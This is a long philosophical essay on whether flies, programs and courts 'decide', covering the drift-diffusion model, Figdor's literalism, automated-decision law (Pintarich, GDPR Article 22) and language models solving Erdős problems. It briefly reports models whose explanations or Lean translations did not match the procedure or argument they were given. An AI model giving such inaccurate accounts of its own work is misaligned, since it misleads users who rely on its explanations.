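The two formulas are closely connected. In the starting case, 88 per cent of decisions end at +1 and 12 per cent at −1, so the average end point is 0.88 − 0.12, or 0.76. Since the total rises by an average of 1 per unit of time, a decision takes 0.76 units on average. For real experiments, researchers also add time for steps that aren't part of the decision, such as taking in the pictures and pressing the key.

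### The experiment with flies

DasGupta, Ferreira and Miesenböck (2014), in *FoxP influences the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision in Drosophila*, tested whether the model also fits flies. According to the University of Oxford press release *Fruit flies show mark of intelligence in thinking before they act*, they first trained flies to avoid one concentration of an odour. They then put the flies in a narrow chamber, too small for flying, with different concentrations of the odour coming from its two ends, and watched which way the flies walked.

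When the concentrations were very different, the flies chose quickly and almost always went to the correct end. DasGupta told the student newspaper Cherwell that decisions took 1.5 seconds in the easier tasks and up to 3 seconds in the harder ones (*Oxford research finds that fruit flies think before acting*, 2014). The flies also made more mistakes as the concentrations became more similar. Both changes agreed quantitatively with the drift-diffusion model. Agreement on both matters because flies that simply guessed more often in hard cases would have made more mistakes without taking longer.

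The researchers also studied flies with a mutation in a gene called FoxP. These flies took longer than normal flies to reach decisions that were no more accurate, and sometimes less so, especially when the concentrations were similar. Reducing the gene's activity in a group of about 200 brain cells, or making those cells leak electrical current, had the same effect. *Think before you act*, from the Centre for Neural Circuits and Behaviour, compares the process to filling a bucket. In a mutant, either the flow of information has become a trickle or "the bucket has sprung a leak".

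The formulas show how a trickle could slow a fly without making it less accurate. If *v* and *s*² both halve, *va*/*s*² stays the same, so the fly is still right 88 per cent of the time in the starting case. But its average decision time doubles, from 0.76 to 1.52.

*Identification of FoxP circuits involved in locomotion and object fixation in Drosophila* describes several abnormalities in the way flies walk when they lack a form of the gene, but these probably don't fully explain why the mutants were slow. A fly that only walked slowly should have been about as slow in easy tasks as in hard ones, and the mutants were slow mainly in hard ones. *Conserved regulation of neurodevelopmental processes and behavior by FoxP in Drosophila* describes a disagreement among researchers about where in the brain the gene is active. The leak experiment avoids this problem because it interfered with the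 cells directly, so it is good evidence that those cells affect how long a fly takes to choose.

Miesenböck told the Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the experiment had shown "similar processes" in flies and people. Figdor's claim is stronger.

### Figdor's literalism

Biologists often write that neurons prefer, plants decide and bacteria communicate. Figdor argued in *On the Proper Domain of Psychological Predicates* (2017) that readers should take such claims literally by default. She called this view Literalism in her book *Pieces of Mind* (2018). According to Literalism, a verb such as "decide" refers to the same kind of process whether a scientist applies it to a student or a fly. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that Literalism is a claim about meaning, and that Figdor doesn't say in the book whether flies really decide or what deciding is.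 However, her argument from the mathematical model clearly supports the conclusion that flies do decide.

An ordinary comparison between a hesitating fly and a hesitating shopper depends on who is looking. Figdor thinks a mathematical model provides better evidence because scientists can try to extend it to a new species but can't make the data fit. She sets out her argument in a blog post, *2. The Evidence*, by adapting a traditional argument for the existence of other people's minds. In the traditional version, my mental states cause my behaviour, other people behave much as I do, and the best explanation is that they have mental states too. In Figdor's version:

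1. My decision-making processes cause my choices.
2. Scientists have a quantitative model that fits my choices and those of others.
3. Either the model represents the same thing in the others as it does in me, or I am unique and it represents something different in them.
4. The first explanation is better because it covers every case.
5. So the others probably have decision-making processes too.

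The "others" include fruit flies. Figdor says that anyone who accepts the traditional argument needs a good reason to reject hers, and can't simply assume that only people decide. In *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)*, she adds that we learn about minds from people, but that this doesn't make people the standard. We already accept this for perception, since few would deny that a hawk sees just because its eyesight differs from ours.

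The third step is the weakest. As Figdor herself explains, a model consists of equations and an interpretation of what they stand for. One of her examples is the Lotka–Volterra model, which describes how the numbers of predators and prey rise and fall. Scientists first used it for sharks and the fish they eat in the Adriatic, and have since applied it to foxes and rabbits, and to wages and jobs. The equations fit both later cases, but the original interpretation carries over only to foxes and rabbits, because wages and jobs are not predators and prey.

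Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, makes the same objection with a different example. Equations for the flow of liquids also predict how traffic moves, but traffic isn't a liquid. She adds that psychologists took it for granted that people decide when they built the drift-diffusion model, so the model was never evidence for that, and it is unclear why its success with flies should be evidence that flies decide.

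Figdor could answer that traffic does flow, even though it isn't a liquid. "Flow" applies to anything that moves in a certain way, whereas calling something a liquid also implies something about what it is. If "decide" is like "flow", the model's good fit might be nearly enough to show that fruit flies decide, but if it is like "liquid", the model leaves out something essential. We can't determine from the mathematics which of the two words "decide" resembles.

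Drayson also argues that other scientific models count against the claim that flies make decisions. Some psychologists describe deciding as identifying a goal, recalling the available options, picking a rule for comparing them and applying it. Nobody has successfully applied models of this kind to flies. Figdor thinks such models take "an ideal hyperrational, baroquely complicated human cognizer" as their standard. Drayson replies that the drift-diffusion model is no less human-centred, since it also began as a model of people.

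Both have a point, but about different decisions. A student who presses a key after half a second probably hasn't gone through a list of options and rules either, yet everyone accepts that the student decided which picture showed the face. The richer models fit decisions such as whether to change jobs, where little supports the comparison with flies.

### Bennett and Hacker on wholes and parts

Bennett and Hacker, who deny that calculators calculate, think some claims about deciding can be rejected without looking at the data. In *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle* (2006), they argue that an experiment can't show a statement to be true unless the statement makes sense. On their view, a psychological verb makes sense only when applied to a being that could show in its behaviour that the verb applies. We learn what "believe" means, for instance, by learning what people say and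 do when they believe something. They don't equate believing with behaving in a certain way, since someone can have a belief without showing it. But they say it makes no sense to ascribe thought to an oyster, because nothing an oyster could do would count as behaving thoughtfully.

They mainly object to the habit of saying that brains think and decide. They call this the "mereological fallacy", after mereology, the study of parts and wholes, because it ascribes to a part what can sensibly be ascribed only to the whole. It is like saying that an aeroplane's engines fly. As they write in their 2003 book, "it is I who think, not my brain" (quoted in Trigg 2021). A small girl who sees the cat run under the sofa can show that she thinks it is there by toddling over to look for it, which no part of her brain can do.

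This objection applies directly to Figdor's claim that neurons prefer things, but much less clearly to flies. A fly is a whole animal that turns, walks towards one end of a chamber and takes longer when the odours are hard to tell apart, which is much more than an oyster does. Bennett and Hacker could accept that the fly decides and object only if someone said that its 200 brain cells did. They would say that the fly decides as it does partly because of what happens in those cells. That would change how the researchers describe their result, but not the result.

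Figdor denies that there is a general fallacy here. She borrows an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, who points out that planets rotate and so do the atomic nuclei inside them. Some verbs therefore apply to both wholes and parts, though others don't, since a dog runs but its leg doesn't. Bennett and Hacker accept something similar, because they allow that a leg can hurt. So they can't show that neurons don't decide just by distinguishing wholes from parts. They also need their claim that deciding requires suitable behaviour, which Figdor rejects.

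Dennett (2007), in *Philosophy as Naive Anthropology*, defends the neuroscientists differently. In passages quoted in Better Movement's *Does The Brain Think?*, he says it is a surprising empirical fact that parts of our brains do things "strikingly like guessing, deciding, believing". Scientists credit these parts only with a weaker kind of belief or decision, without the usual connotations of responsibility and comprehension. This helps explain how a brain can produce a person. We can divide the person into simpler agents, and those into still simpler ones, until they are so stupid that a machine could replace them.

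Bennett and Hacker answer that saying a brain part "sort of" decides only sort of explains anything. They also point out that resemblances are easy to find, since brains and oceans are both grey and wrinkled and have currents running through them. That is a fair criticism of loose comparisons, but the drift-diffusion model isn't one, because it predicts how speed and accuracy change together. Bennett and Hacker accept that borrowing concepts can be fruitful in science, as when physicists based a testable mathematical theory of electricity on the flow of water. The work on flies seems to meet that standard. Still, electric current isn't water, so a borrowed word can change its meaning even when the comparison is fruitful. This suits Dennett's weaker sort of deciding better than Figdor's view, which requires the word to mean the same thing throughout.

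According to a review of *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2008), the book that records the debate, Searle replies that Bennett and Hacker confuse the rules for saying, based on behaviour, that someone has a mental state with what it is to have one. He argues that although a brain can't groan or limp, pain could still be in the brain, where he thinks all conscious states are. Bennett and Hacker reply that they never confused the two and were discussing only which statements make sense. They add that if Searle were right that people are brains with bodies, a man six feet tall would really be seven inches tall.

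Searle's distinction seems sound even if his view about where pain is located isn't. We recognise other people's decisions mainly by what they say and do, but it doesn't follow that deciding requires such words or actions. Figdor needs the same distinction, since she wants scientists to be free to discover decisions where the usual signs are missing. But the distinction also applies to mathematical models, because a model's fit may be a sign of a decision without being what makes something a decision.

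### What else a decision needs

The equation behind the model also describes how a particle moves in a fluid, a purely physical process that nobody would call a decision. A grain of pollen, for example, might start halfway along a narrow tube of water that is sticky at both ends. A slow current carries the grain one way, while collisions with water molecules knock it about at random. If *v* is the speed of the current, *s* the strength of the knocks and *a* the distance from the start to either end, the earlier formulas apply exactly. With all three set to 1, the grain sticks at the downstream end 88 per cent of the time, after 0.76 units of time on average.

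Figdor foresaw such cases. In a passage that Drayson quotes, she says that if the model fitted a body of water, this would be "relevant scientific evidence that the body of water makes decisions". She thinks we would still have "legitimate scientific reasons" to reject that conclusion. Drayson replies that we may have such reasons about flies too.

Comparing the fly with the pollen grain suggests some of those reasons. The grain doesn't respond to its position in the tube as evidence about anything, but in the fly, whatever accumulates depends on which end smells stronger and controls where the fly goes. The fly can also make a mistake by walking towards the concentration it has learned to avoid, whereas a grain sticking at the upstream end is unlikely but isn't a mistake.

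A short program on a laptop can also run the model by adding up random numbers with an average of *v* until the total reaches +*a* or −*a*. Over many runs, its results will match the table. However, the random numbers aren't evidence of anything, so the program is more like the pollen grain than the fly, and at most it simulates a decision.

That changes if someone puts the laptop on a motorised cart with an odour sensor on each side. Suppose that every tenth of a second the program adds the difference between the two noisy readings to its total, and when the total reaches a threshold, the cart drives away from the side that the total indicates has the stronger smell. The cart will take longer to respond and make more mistakes when the smells are similar. Raising the threshold will make it more accurate but even slower. The cart has evidence, acts on it, and can go the wrong way.

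Literalism seems to imply that the cart decides. Figdor has so far applied her view only to living things. When Tony Wagstaff, a reader of her blog, raised the case of memristors (electronic components whose resistance depends on past current), she answered that she hadn't argued that they have mental states. But she had also called the restriction to biology "empirical, not conceptual or logical" and said that advances in AI might end it. Wagstaff thought that a working computer, unlike a person, has no choice about whether to perform a calculation. Figdor replied that if deciding requires that kind of free will, it is debatable whether people decide either.

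She could better resist the conclusion about the cart by arguing that its fit with the model reveals no unexpected similarity, because an engineer designed it to match. The flies' fit was a discovery, since nobody designed them. But the cart's design affects only how we know that it accumulates information up to a threshold. We know this because someone wrote the program, whereas we need evidence to find it out about flies. If that process, together with the use of real evidence to guide action, makes "the fly decides" true, it also makes "the cart decides" true.

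A fly is alive, has needs and does a great deal besides walking away from smells, all of which may well matter to whether something decides. But the experiment didn't test any of this, and the model has no term for it. If it is essential to deciding, the fit between the model and the flies isn't enough to show that flies decide in the sense that people do.

Drayson says that Figdor sometimes seems to let such models determine what verbs like "decide" refer to, so that whatever fits the drift-diffusion model decides and nothing else does. The cart would then decide, but Samuel's program wouldn't, because the program doesn't gather noisy evidence up to a threshold. A woman who spends a month considering whether to move abroad wouldn't be deciding either, unless the model also fits slower choices. That is hard to believe, and the model seems instead to describe one way of making one kind of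 decision.

In that kind of decision, people work out which of two things is true. The student decides which picture shows the face, but the experimenter has already set the response, which is to press the matching key. The fly's training and the cart's program also set the response in advance. "Decide" here is close to "judge" or "tell", as when a referee decides whether a ball was out.

In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor discusses what she considers the strongest rival to Literalism, the view that scientists mean "decide" literally but in a different sense. She challenges her opponents to separate the senses in a principled way that doesn't assume the answer. The difference between deciding what is the case and deciding what to do offers a reply. It is principled, and it doesn't favour people, because they make both kinds of decision. An opponent of Literalism can therefore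 accept that the student, the fly and the cart all decide which picture or smell is which, but deny that this shows that the fly or the cart ever decides what to do.

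## What the law counts as a decision when a computer writes the letter

Courts sometimes have to determine whether a decision was made, because people's rights depend on the answer. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), the Federal Court of Australia considered a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel most of the interest on a man's tax debt. The official responsible hadn't decided to cancel the interest or read the letter.

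### The tax office's letter

Joseph Pintarich had filed several tax returns late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office told him he owed $1,156,787.72, including about $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, and the request went to Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart.

Pintarich and Celantano spoke by telephone in early December but came away with different ideas of what they had agreed. Celantano noted that Pintarich had to pay the tax in full "whilst we consider" the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he paid by February it would "all be over and done with". He asked for this in writing to show his bank.

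Celantano then typed some information into a template, and a computer produced a letter that was sent without him seeing it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including interest up to that date. The sum was $317,672.29 less than the total in November. Celantano couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got into the letter. Relying on the letter, Pintarich's bank lent him the money, and he paid on time.

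The office later refused to waive the earlier interest and demanded a further $344,604.90. It told Pintarich it had sent the December letter by mistake, and in May 2016 it agreed to waive only part of the interest. Pintarich went to court, arguing that the office had used its power to waive the interest in December 2014 and couldn't use it again. Both sides accepted that he would win if the office had made a decision in December.

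### What the majority required

Pintarich lost his appeal by two judges to one. The majority agreed with him that the letter, read naturally, meant the lump sum would settle the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an objective manifestation of that conclusion.

They based this test on an earlier case about a member of a refugee tribunal, who had signed his ruling and handed it to staff before new submissions arrived. Nobody doubted that he had made up his mind, so the question was whether he had done enough to make his ruling final. In Pintarich's case, by contrast, the office had sent a letter, but nobody there had reached a conclusion about the interest. Celantano wrongly believed that he had no authority to waive more than $75,000, and he went on considering the request for months. He had decided to give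 Pintarich until the end of January to pay, but the majority treated that as a separate matter.

The majority's first requirement is close to what Mele means by deciding, since Celantano never formed an intention to waive the interest. The trial judge had asked for more. He thought a decision required "deliberation, assessment and/or analysis", which is nearer to Moor's broad sense of making a decision. If reaching a conclusion is enough, an official who makes up his mind in a second for a bad reason has presumably still decided.

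The majority also accepted that their test might not fit every case. In one case they discussed, two organisations had applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The local council approved one application, and a court held that in doing so it had refused the other, even if nobody had considered refusing it.

### Kerr's dissent

Justice Kerr would have ruled for Pintarich. He thought the court should ask whether Celantano had acted within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand the result as a decision. Celantano had been assigned the request, had the authority to grant it, and deliberately created the letter. By contrast, people could safely ignore a tax demand from a dog catcher, who has no authority to issue one. Kerr compared Celantano to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs it without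 checking. He added that a court order is a decision even if it doesn't express what the judge intended, although there are procedures for correcting it.

Kerr added that technology was changing how agencies reach decisions. A complex decision involving no human mental process had once been inconceivable but was "rapidly becoming unexceptional". He thought the legal idea of a decision had to change accordingly.

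The disagreement arises partly because "decision" can mean either making up one's mind or performing an official act. An official act is rather like a promise, in that it can count whatever the person was thinking. Someone who promises to help a friend move house, with no intention of doing so, has still made a promise. A cricket umpire who raises a finger while thinking about something else has given the batsman out, at least until he corrects himself.

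The majority seem right that Celantano never made up his mind to waive the interest. But Kerr has the better argument about whether the letter should bind the tax office, because Pintarich could not have known what Celantano was thinking. The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair and leave people unsure whether they could rely on official letters, though they expected such cases to be rare.

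Kerr's approach makes it easier for a computer's output to count as a decision, but it doesn't show that the computer decides as a person does. A coin toss can determine which football team kicks off because the rules give it that effect, even though the coin doesn't think.

### Statutes that let a program decide

The court ruled that no official had decided to waive the interest, and nobody argued that the program had. The court did not rule that computers can't make decisions. The program put the details Celantano entered into a standard letter. No evidence suggested that it had compared waiving the interest with charging it, so it did much less than Samuel's checkers program. Parliament had also given the power to waive interest to the Commissioner of Taxation, who had delegated it to officials.

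Some Australian statutes allow programs to make official decisions. Kerr gave the example of section 66 of the Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a program's decision stands as the decision of a government agency. *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (Huggins, 2018) mentions a July 2017 news article that listed 29 provisions, across 11 federal agencies, authorising computers to make decisions.

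Under a provision like this, nobody has to reach a conclusion about a particular application. The law gives the program's output the effect an official's decision would have had. But legislators can give one thing the legal effects of another without making the two alike. If Parliament set up a lottery to allocate fishing permits, the result of each draw could also stand as the agency's decision. In Moor's terms, such a statute deals with the power to make decisions, not the ability to make them.

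Where no such statute applies, a program might refuse someone a benefit without anybody having made a decision that person could challenge, because the majority's test requires a mental process. Huggins argues that administrative law may need to change to protect people in this position. In October 2018 the High Court, Australia's highest court, refused to hear a further appeal, which she regards as a missed opportunity. A senior tax official later told a Senate hearing that the office would take steps to make its automated letters reliable.

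Huggins also points to "robodebt", an automated scheme for recovering alleged welfare overpayments, which a Senate committee criticised in 2017 for lacking procedural fairness. In 2023, a royal commission into the scheme recommended that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automation in public services. From 10 December 2026, a narrower reform will require organisations covered by Australia's Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies any use of personal information in programs that make, or contribute substantially to, decisions with significant effects on people. This disclosure requirement doesn't replace the majority's test.

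### Credit scores as decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or based on the person's explicit consent. The article presupposes that a decision can occur without the mental process that the Australian majority required.

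The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first interpreted this article in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the question as whether giving someone a score can be a decision. According to the judgment, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA what data it held on her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but said that the details were a trade secret and that its clients made the actual decisions.

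The court held that producing the score was itself a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the court thought the word broad enough to include calculating someone's creditworthiness. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

The CJEU also worried about a gap in the law that would leave borrowers unable to get their scores explained. If the score were only a preparatory step, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. The bank would have made the decision, but it generally couldn't explain the score because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

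This is a good reason to give borrowers rights against SCHUFA, but it relies on a special meaning of "decision". Suppose two banks receive the same score from SCHUFA. One refuses anyone with a score that low, while the other gives scores little weight. SCHUFA's program does the same thing in both cases, but on the court's reasoning the score is a decision only in the first. The same was true of the European Commission's example of hiring software. The ruling therefore doesn't imply that the program does what a loan officer does when deciding. The court also attributed the automated decision-making to the company, not to its computer.

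A credit score is also an estimate of what will happen, and someone still has to decide what to do about it. Suppose a bank gains €10 when a borrower repays a loan and loses €90 when a borrower doesn't. The bank breaks even if 90 per cent of borrowers repay, because 90 gains of €10 equal 10 losses of €90. If it loses only €40 on each bad loan, it breaks even at 80 per cent. The same applicant, with an 85 per cent chance of repaying, would be a bad risk for the bank in the first case and a good one in the second. Neither calculation includes the harm that a refusal does to the applicant, unless someone at the bank decides to include it.

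### The right to an explanation

In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her not creditworthy. The company that produced the assessment told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. Its information also indicated that her credit standing was very good, the opposite of the result it had given the phone company.

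The court held that she had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not contest the result without understanding the reasons for it. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must take the matter to an authority or a court, which will weigh both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

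The requirement to explain what the system "actually applied" is important because the language model that added 36 and 59 produced a clear explanation of carrying the 1 but had used a different procedure. An explanation like that might satisfy a customer without helping her find out what went wrong.

Even an accurate explanation may not do everything a person's reasons do. If a loan officer turns down an applicant partly because of where he lives, the applicant can ask why his address should matter, and the officer may defend the rule or change her mind. An explanation of a scoring program can show that his address lowered his score, but not that lenders ought to use addresses, and somebody at the company would have to answer that objection. The GDPR partly deals with this by giving people the right to have a human intervene in automated decisions based on a contract or on consent.

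### Meaningful human involvement

Because Article 22 covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, a company might try to avoid it by having an employee approve every result. The UK, which has its own version of the GDPR, addressed this in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone.

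Celantano's letter shows why it isn't enough for a person to take part in some part of the process. He chose to create the letter and typed in the details, but he had no influence over its most important sentence because he didn't know it was there. An employee who approves 300 loan refusals in an hour has 12 seconds for each and may have little more influence than Celantano did.

It is hard to tell whether someone's involvement is meaningful. An employee who never overrules a program may be paying no attention, or may have checked every case and found nothing wrong. One way to find out would be to slip in cases with obvious errors and see whether the employee notices them. The employee's involvement is meaningful only if they would have changed the outcome in a case that called for it.

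Employees may also have reasons not to intervene. The legal scholar Karen Yeung warned in a 2019 report for the Council of Europe that people who supervise automated systems may become "moral crumple zones". They take the blame when something goes wrong, as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash, though they control only part of the system.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies and agencies may make solely automated decisions. Under the proposal, such a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Neither the UK test nor the proposal depends on whether a machine can literally decide. If an employee's approval is an empty formality, the process counts as automated, but this doesn't mean that the machine literally made the decision the employee failed to make.

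### The people who chose the criteria

Robin Hill, who teaches philosophy at the University of Wyoming, argues in *Articulation of Decision Responsibility* (2018) that it is a mistake to say an algorithm decides anything, because a program only carries out decisions that people made earlier. Her main example is COMPAS, a program used in American courts to estimate how likely offenders are to commit further crimes. On her view, "COMPAS decides that one offender is more dangerous than another" is short for saying that the staff of a software company chose certain factors and fixed their importance in advance, and that those factors give the first offender a higher score.

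Hill admits that such paraphrases are unwieldy. People can say that a wheel wobbles or a fuel line clogs without implying that cars think, but there are few comparable verbs for programs. She considers "the program derives" and "the program fulfills" and finds both lame. Her best suggestion is "the result of the programmed assumptions is", though people seem unlikely to adopt it.

Her argument works well for simple rules. If an investor programs a computer to sell a share once it has lost 10 per cent of its value, the investor made the decision, just as someone who sets an alarm has decided when to get up. As Hill says, the decision wasn't made on the spot, because it took no account of the circumstances at the time.

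Programs that learn are harder to describe in this way. Samuel did not choose the weights his checkers program arrived at or know which moves it would make. Hill answers that designers of learning systems still choose the training examples or plan to look for patterns in the data. That is true, but a medical school also chooses the cases its students learn from, and we don't say the school makes the diagnoses they later make as doctors.

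Hill also argues that programs don't decide because their code determines every step, so they never make an unpredictable choice. *Algorithms Don't Make Decisions!* (2020) also claims that "computation can never make a decision". But if deciding requires an unpredictable choice, people may not decide either, as Dietrich argued. It would also be strange to say that a friend who always orders the same dish never chooses it, just because everyone knows what he will order.

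Hill is right, however, that saying "the algorithm decided" can hide the people involved. In the lending example, somebody chose to count the bank's losses and leave out the harm to the applicant, whether or not the program also made a decision. A manager who orders his staff to refuse every applicant from a certain area is responsible for the order, even if each employee decides how to apply it. So we can hold the designers and owners of machines responsible without showing that machines never decide.

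### Whether officials owe people a human decision

Finding the people responsible doesn't give the person affected everything a human decision might have. *Responsibility and Automated Decision Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) notes that even the most accurate system may make errors and that technically correct outputs may be harmful, so somebody has to be accountable. The philosopher Christine Susienka goes further in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), arguing that something can be missing even when an automated decision is correct and there is nothing to blame anyone for.

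Susienka's examples include a judge who sentences a defendant and a doctor who decides on a patient's treatment. Judges and doctors have duties to the particular people in front of them, and she thinks one of these duties is "recognition respect", the respect we owe people simply because they are human moral agents. To show this respect, someone has to understand what the decision will mean for the person's life, endorse the decision and bear its moral weight. An AI system may recommend the same sentence as an expert judge, but on her view it can't take responsibility for imposing that sentence. A judge who only reports the system's output doesn't take responsibility either.

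Susienka also objects that AI systems treat people as members of statistical groups. She says she deserves a judgement about her own case, not a report about people who resemble her in limited respects. This seems to be her weaker argument, because doctors also rely on how similar patients fared, and a patient would have reason to complain if they didn't. But she can fairly demand that someone consider whether the statistics leave out anything about her case.

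Human officials often fail to meet Susienka's standard. They may be tired, prejudiced or in a hurry, and an official who has handled thousands of files may stop thinking about the people in them. Even sympathetic attention doesn't guarantee a good result. According to Pintarich, Celantano listened to him describe his long divorce and said he knew what he was going through. Celantano still sent him a misleading letter without reading it.

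Susienka acknowledges this problem and accepts that someone who has suffered from biased officials might prefer an automated decision, but she worries that turning to machines would mean giving up on improving ourselves. Machines also can't fail in a duty as people can, because they can't have duties. A defendant can reproach a judge for not listening, and an appeal court may order a new hearing, but it would make no sense to reproach a program for its indifference.

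But this reply doesn't help a defendant whom a judge sentences unjustly when a program would have recommended a fair sentence. If the program were much more accurate, many defendants would reasonably choose it. Susienka claims only that people have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and thinks the public should debate which ones. Few people would feel that a phone company had failed to respect their dignity because nobody agonised over a contract worth €10 a month. They would mainly want it to get the facts right and correct its mistakes.

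Her argument also concerns what officials owe people, which is different from what deciding requires. A judge who thinks about lunch while passing sentence has treated the defendant badly, but has still decided the sentence. Bearing the moral weight of a decision is part of doing a judge's job properly, but a judge can decide without it. An automated court might literally decide its cases and still fail to give defendants something they deserve.

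## Whether language models solve the mathematics problems they answer

Mathematics is a good place to look for machines that literally solve problems, because a proof is valid or invalid whoever wrote it. A defendant may have reason to want a human judge even if a program would recommend the same sentence, but it is harder to see why anyone would need a human proof. In 2026, language models began to answer questions that mathematicians had failed to answer for decades, so the models can't simply have copied the answers.

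### The results so far

In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a set of 68 unsolved problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or studied. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) explains that the mathematician Thomas Bloom picked them from 652 open problems for their difficulty and interest. Each of five models had one attempt at each problem, with 72 hours and $300 to spend on computing. The models had to write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, and the other models solved none.

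With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five problems. It succeeded in all six attempts at one of them, but in only one of three attempts at each of two others. Another 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. Getting the five solutions cost more than $220,000 in computing, most of it spent on failed attempts.

According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or models had solved 17 of the 68 by 29 October. Many of these solutions came from OpenAI, which on 6 October had released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all produced by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer's *On mass-produced math* (2026), OpenAI claims that the model fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 and solved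 special cases of another 27 per cent. If that is right, the model fully solved about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of those it tried.

About 42 per cent of the main results came with a Lean proof. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. It also revised 14 others (Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some of the proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones (Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026)). He worries mainly about the proofs that nobody has translated into Lean.

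### What a Lean proof establishes

Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. In Epoch AI's tests, another program also confirmed that the model had proved exactly the statement it was given, using only permitted axioms. This is a very strong check, but someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches what mathematicians had in mind. In Epoch AI's set, Bloom reviewed the statements that an AI system had translated. Four days after OpenAI's manuscripts came out, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet done the same for them.

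A Lean proof also doesn't show that the accompanying written argument is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked Astra to translate a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the factorisation gives −1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). A user who knew only that the code passed might conclude that the original argument was sound.

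The same thing can happen in serious work. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. Bastounis and colleagues found that the Lean proof differs from the written one. In one step, for example, the written proof bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean code needs five. They say only that the code doesn't confirm the written proof, not that the proof is wrong. OpenAI answered that its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

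In October, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is mathematically consistent. Five physicists convened by OpenAI confirmed that about a million lines of Lean code matched the problem, but said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page written proof (Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*). If a problem counted as solved only once a person understood the solution, this one might still be open. It seems more natural to say that the model has solved it and that people don't yet understand how. "Solve" would then be an achievement verb that requires only a correct answer.

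### Who did what on the unit distance problem

The model's contribution is easier to see when mathematicians have understood the proof. In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a square with sides one unit long give four pairs, while two equilateral triangles of the same side length that share a side give five. Erdős conjectured that, for large numbers of points, arrangements based on a square grid were close to the best possible. He offered $500 for a disproof, according to The Decoder.

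According to Science News' *AI cracked an Erdős math problem. Now experts want guardrails*, OpenAI's researchers gave an unreleased model the conjecture "and walked away". OpenAI published the resulting disproof in May 2026. In the new arrangement, each time the number of points doubles, the number of pairs per point rises by about 1 per cent. Erdős's conjecture implied that no fixed percentage gain, however small, could continue indefinitely. The model did not find the maximum number of pairs, and a wide gap remains between its arrangement and the known upper limit.

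People then improved the writing of the proof with help from Codex, an OpenAI coding system. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) checked the proof and produced a simpler and somewhat more general version in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*. They trace its crucial ideas to earlier mathematicians. Bloom and others later used similar techniques on another of Erdős's questions, the sum-product conjecture. According to Smithsonian magazine, Bloom said that people try harder once they know something might be possible.

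Erdős posed the problem, OpenAI's researchers selected it, the model found the proof, and mathematicians checked the proof and saw what else it could be used for. The model did a much larger share of the work than the General Problem Solver, which could only work on problems that people had already formulated in detail. OpenAI's model started with a question about dots on a plane and answered it with ideas from number theory. That is like realising that the colours of the squares matter in the domino puzzle. A mathematician who answered a colleague's question in this way, and left others to develop the answer, would have solved the problem.

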